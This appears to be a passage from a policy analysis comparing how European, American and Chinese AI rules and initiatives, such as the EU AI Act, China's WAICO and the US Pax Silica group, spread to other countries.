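European law should eventually affect American and Chinese suppliers of recruitment tools more than either country's standards do. From December 2027, they will need to meet the EU's requirements or give up their European customers. The White House accord creates no legal duties and doesn't deal with recruitment, and China's most detailed standards concern public chatbots and what they may say.

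A European rule may not change a product everywhere. A supplier may sell one version worldwide because it is cheaper to maintain, in which case an applicant in Ohio benefits from the rule. It could also sell a separate European version, or leave the European market if sales there are small. Until the rules apply, any claim about which option companies will choose is a forecast.

The case is weaker for the most capable general models, where the EU relies for now on a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The companies that signed already had their own safety frameworks, so it is hard to tell how much the code changed their practices. Still, the EU's legal duties for general-purpose models back the code, which gives it more force in Europe than an American or Chinese text has.

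Labelling may provide an earlier test. The Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, 11 months after China began requiring labels on AI-generated content. A company that sells an image generator in both markets may design one labelling system to satisfy both sets of rules. If it used that system in countries with no labelling law, China and the EU could both reasonably claim some credit.

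### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built an organisation for developing countries, most of which lack Europe's large market and legal expertise. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Caixin Global lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders. Serbia and Belarus also joined, according to CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). WAICO is an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. It operates outside the United Nations, though the UN Secretary-General attended the signing.

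Its mandate covers more than cooperation on governance and standards. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, points out that it also includes development, innovation and narrowing the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't. Little is known about its funding or how it will make decisions.

President Xi's promises at the launch were mostly practical. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 training places, set up cooperation centres with regional groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and install an AI weather-warning system in 30 countries. If WAICO's members took all the training places, each would get about 35 a year. Those places could matter a good deal to a small ministry, where the two or three officials who understand AI may also write the rules.

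Opinions differ on how WAICO could affect standards. Michael Caster of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, also quoted by CEIAS, thinks that institutions shape what people accept as best practice by training officials, convening governments and setting technical standards. Members could then promote Chinese approaches in more influential bodies. Blablová expects norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents, and sees WAICO so far mainly as a way to group work that China was already doing with individual countries. Some participants in the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised dismissed it as being for show.

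The sceptics have the stronger case for now, because the launch produced no technical standard for members to adopt. But 29 governments would be a useful bloc at the ITU, and some may also vote at ISO and IEC. Caster's prediction would look much stronger if WAICO members began to support Chinese drafts that they had previously ignored.

China is promoting its agent standards separately. State television reported in July that an English translation was available, that Russian and Arabic versions would follow, and that China planned to promote the series with ASEAN and other regions. Foreign engineers can now judge the text, which removes one obstacle to adoption, but a translation doesn't show that anyone outside China has used the standards.

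In a less noticed initiative, the Chinese research academy CAICT used an ITU summit in Geneva in July to invite organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. If a laboratory in Jakarta built its first safety tests from that pool, CAICT's choices about what to measure could become normal there without any committee voting on them. The same would be true of a laboratory that started with CAISI's methods.

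### The American offer

The American counterpart is mainly an export programme. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for selling allies "full-stack American AI technology packages", which combine chips, models, software and standards. Brookings' *The American AI Stack and the World* summarises an October 2025 conference at which speakers discussed other countries' plans for "sovereign AI", in which a country tries to control some parts of its AI supply, such as data or computing, and gets the rest from partners. One speaker, Pablo Chavez, counted more than 100 such projects worldwide since the launch of ChatGPT.

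Other countries might well accept American chips without American rules. A health ministry could run a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia hardware, under a data law copied from Europe. Selling the chips would spread American safety practices only if the contract required them, for example outside testing or prompt incident reports.

The State Department also leads Pax Silica, a group set up in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, where the United States and 34 other countries endorsed a statement in favour of AI growth. The group's closest thing to a technical scheme is a planned platform for verifying and speeding up shipments of chips and minerals. The platform will start with a trial in Panama and would not test AI models.

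Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later, and its president offered to host WAICO's Central Asian office. This is a reasonable policy for a country that wants investment from both the United States and China, but it shows that joining either group is weak evidence that a country has chosen one power's standards.

American policy has also made buyers worry about losing access to American models. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories wanted assurances about access after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. A ministry that fears losing access to a model may be reluctant to base its safety procedures on that supplier's tools. Some companies have already turned to Chinese models, or to a mix of Chinese and American ones, where American models were harder to get or too expensive.

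### Sales, downloads, laws and signatures

A foreign government has fully adopted a standard when its law, regulator or contracts require it. Tanner and colleagues, CEIAS and Caixin Global describe WAICO and Pax Silica but name no member of either that requires a Chinese or American AI safety standard. Such cases may exist, since ministries seldom announce which standards their tenders require, and a proper search would have to cover many languages.

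Weaker forms of adoption are easier to find. In 2023 Singapore and NIST published a mapping between Singapore's AI testing framework and NIST's risk framework. The mapping lets companies satisfy both frameworks with less paperwork, and it probably makes American terms more familiar in Singapore. But Singapore kept its own framework, and NIST's framework has no pass marks that Singapore could have adopted.

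Market share most clearly affects how systems connect. The protocols MCP and A2A spread because developers found them useful and large cloud companies supported them, with no treaty and hardly any help from NIST. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with China's 15 per cent, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI. This favours American protocols but matters much less for safety rules. Developers adopt a protocol because their products won't connect without it, but they face no similar penalty for skipping a test for dangerous capabilities.

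Open-weight models also give China influence abroad, since downloads can spread both political restrictions and weak safeguards. Alicia García Herrero, an economist quoted by CEIAS, argues that giving models away makes it hard for Chinese developers to earn profits. If so, they may have less money for safety testing and for supporting foreign users. Blablová sees an opportunity for WAICO to encourage stricter testing of Chinese models, which would benefit people in every country that downloads them.

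Law is slower but can reach companies that don't want to change. Europe's high-risk rules and China's planned identity codes are both legal requirements that depend on control of a large market. Peru could copy either one, but a foreign developer might decide that Peruvian sales didn't justify the expense of complying. Smaller countries therefore have a strong reason to copy requirements that suppliers already meet elsewhere, which gives an advantage to whichever large market finishes its rules first.

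Diplomacy seems to have had the least effect on safety practice so far, partly because many governments want it to help them build their own capacity. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance in July. Governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A poor country's government is likely to be more interested in an offer of training or cheap computing power than in a better test for loss of control. If the donor's engineers then install the system, they will probably choose its safety settings too.
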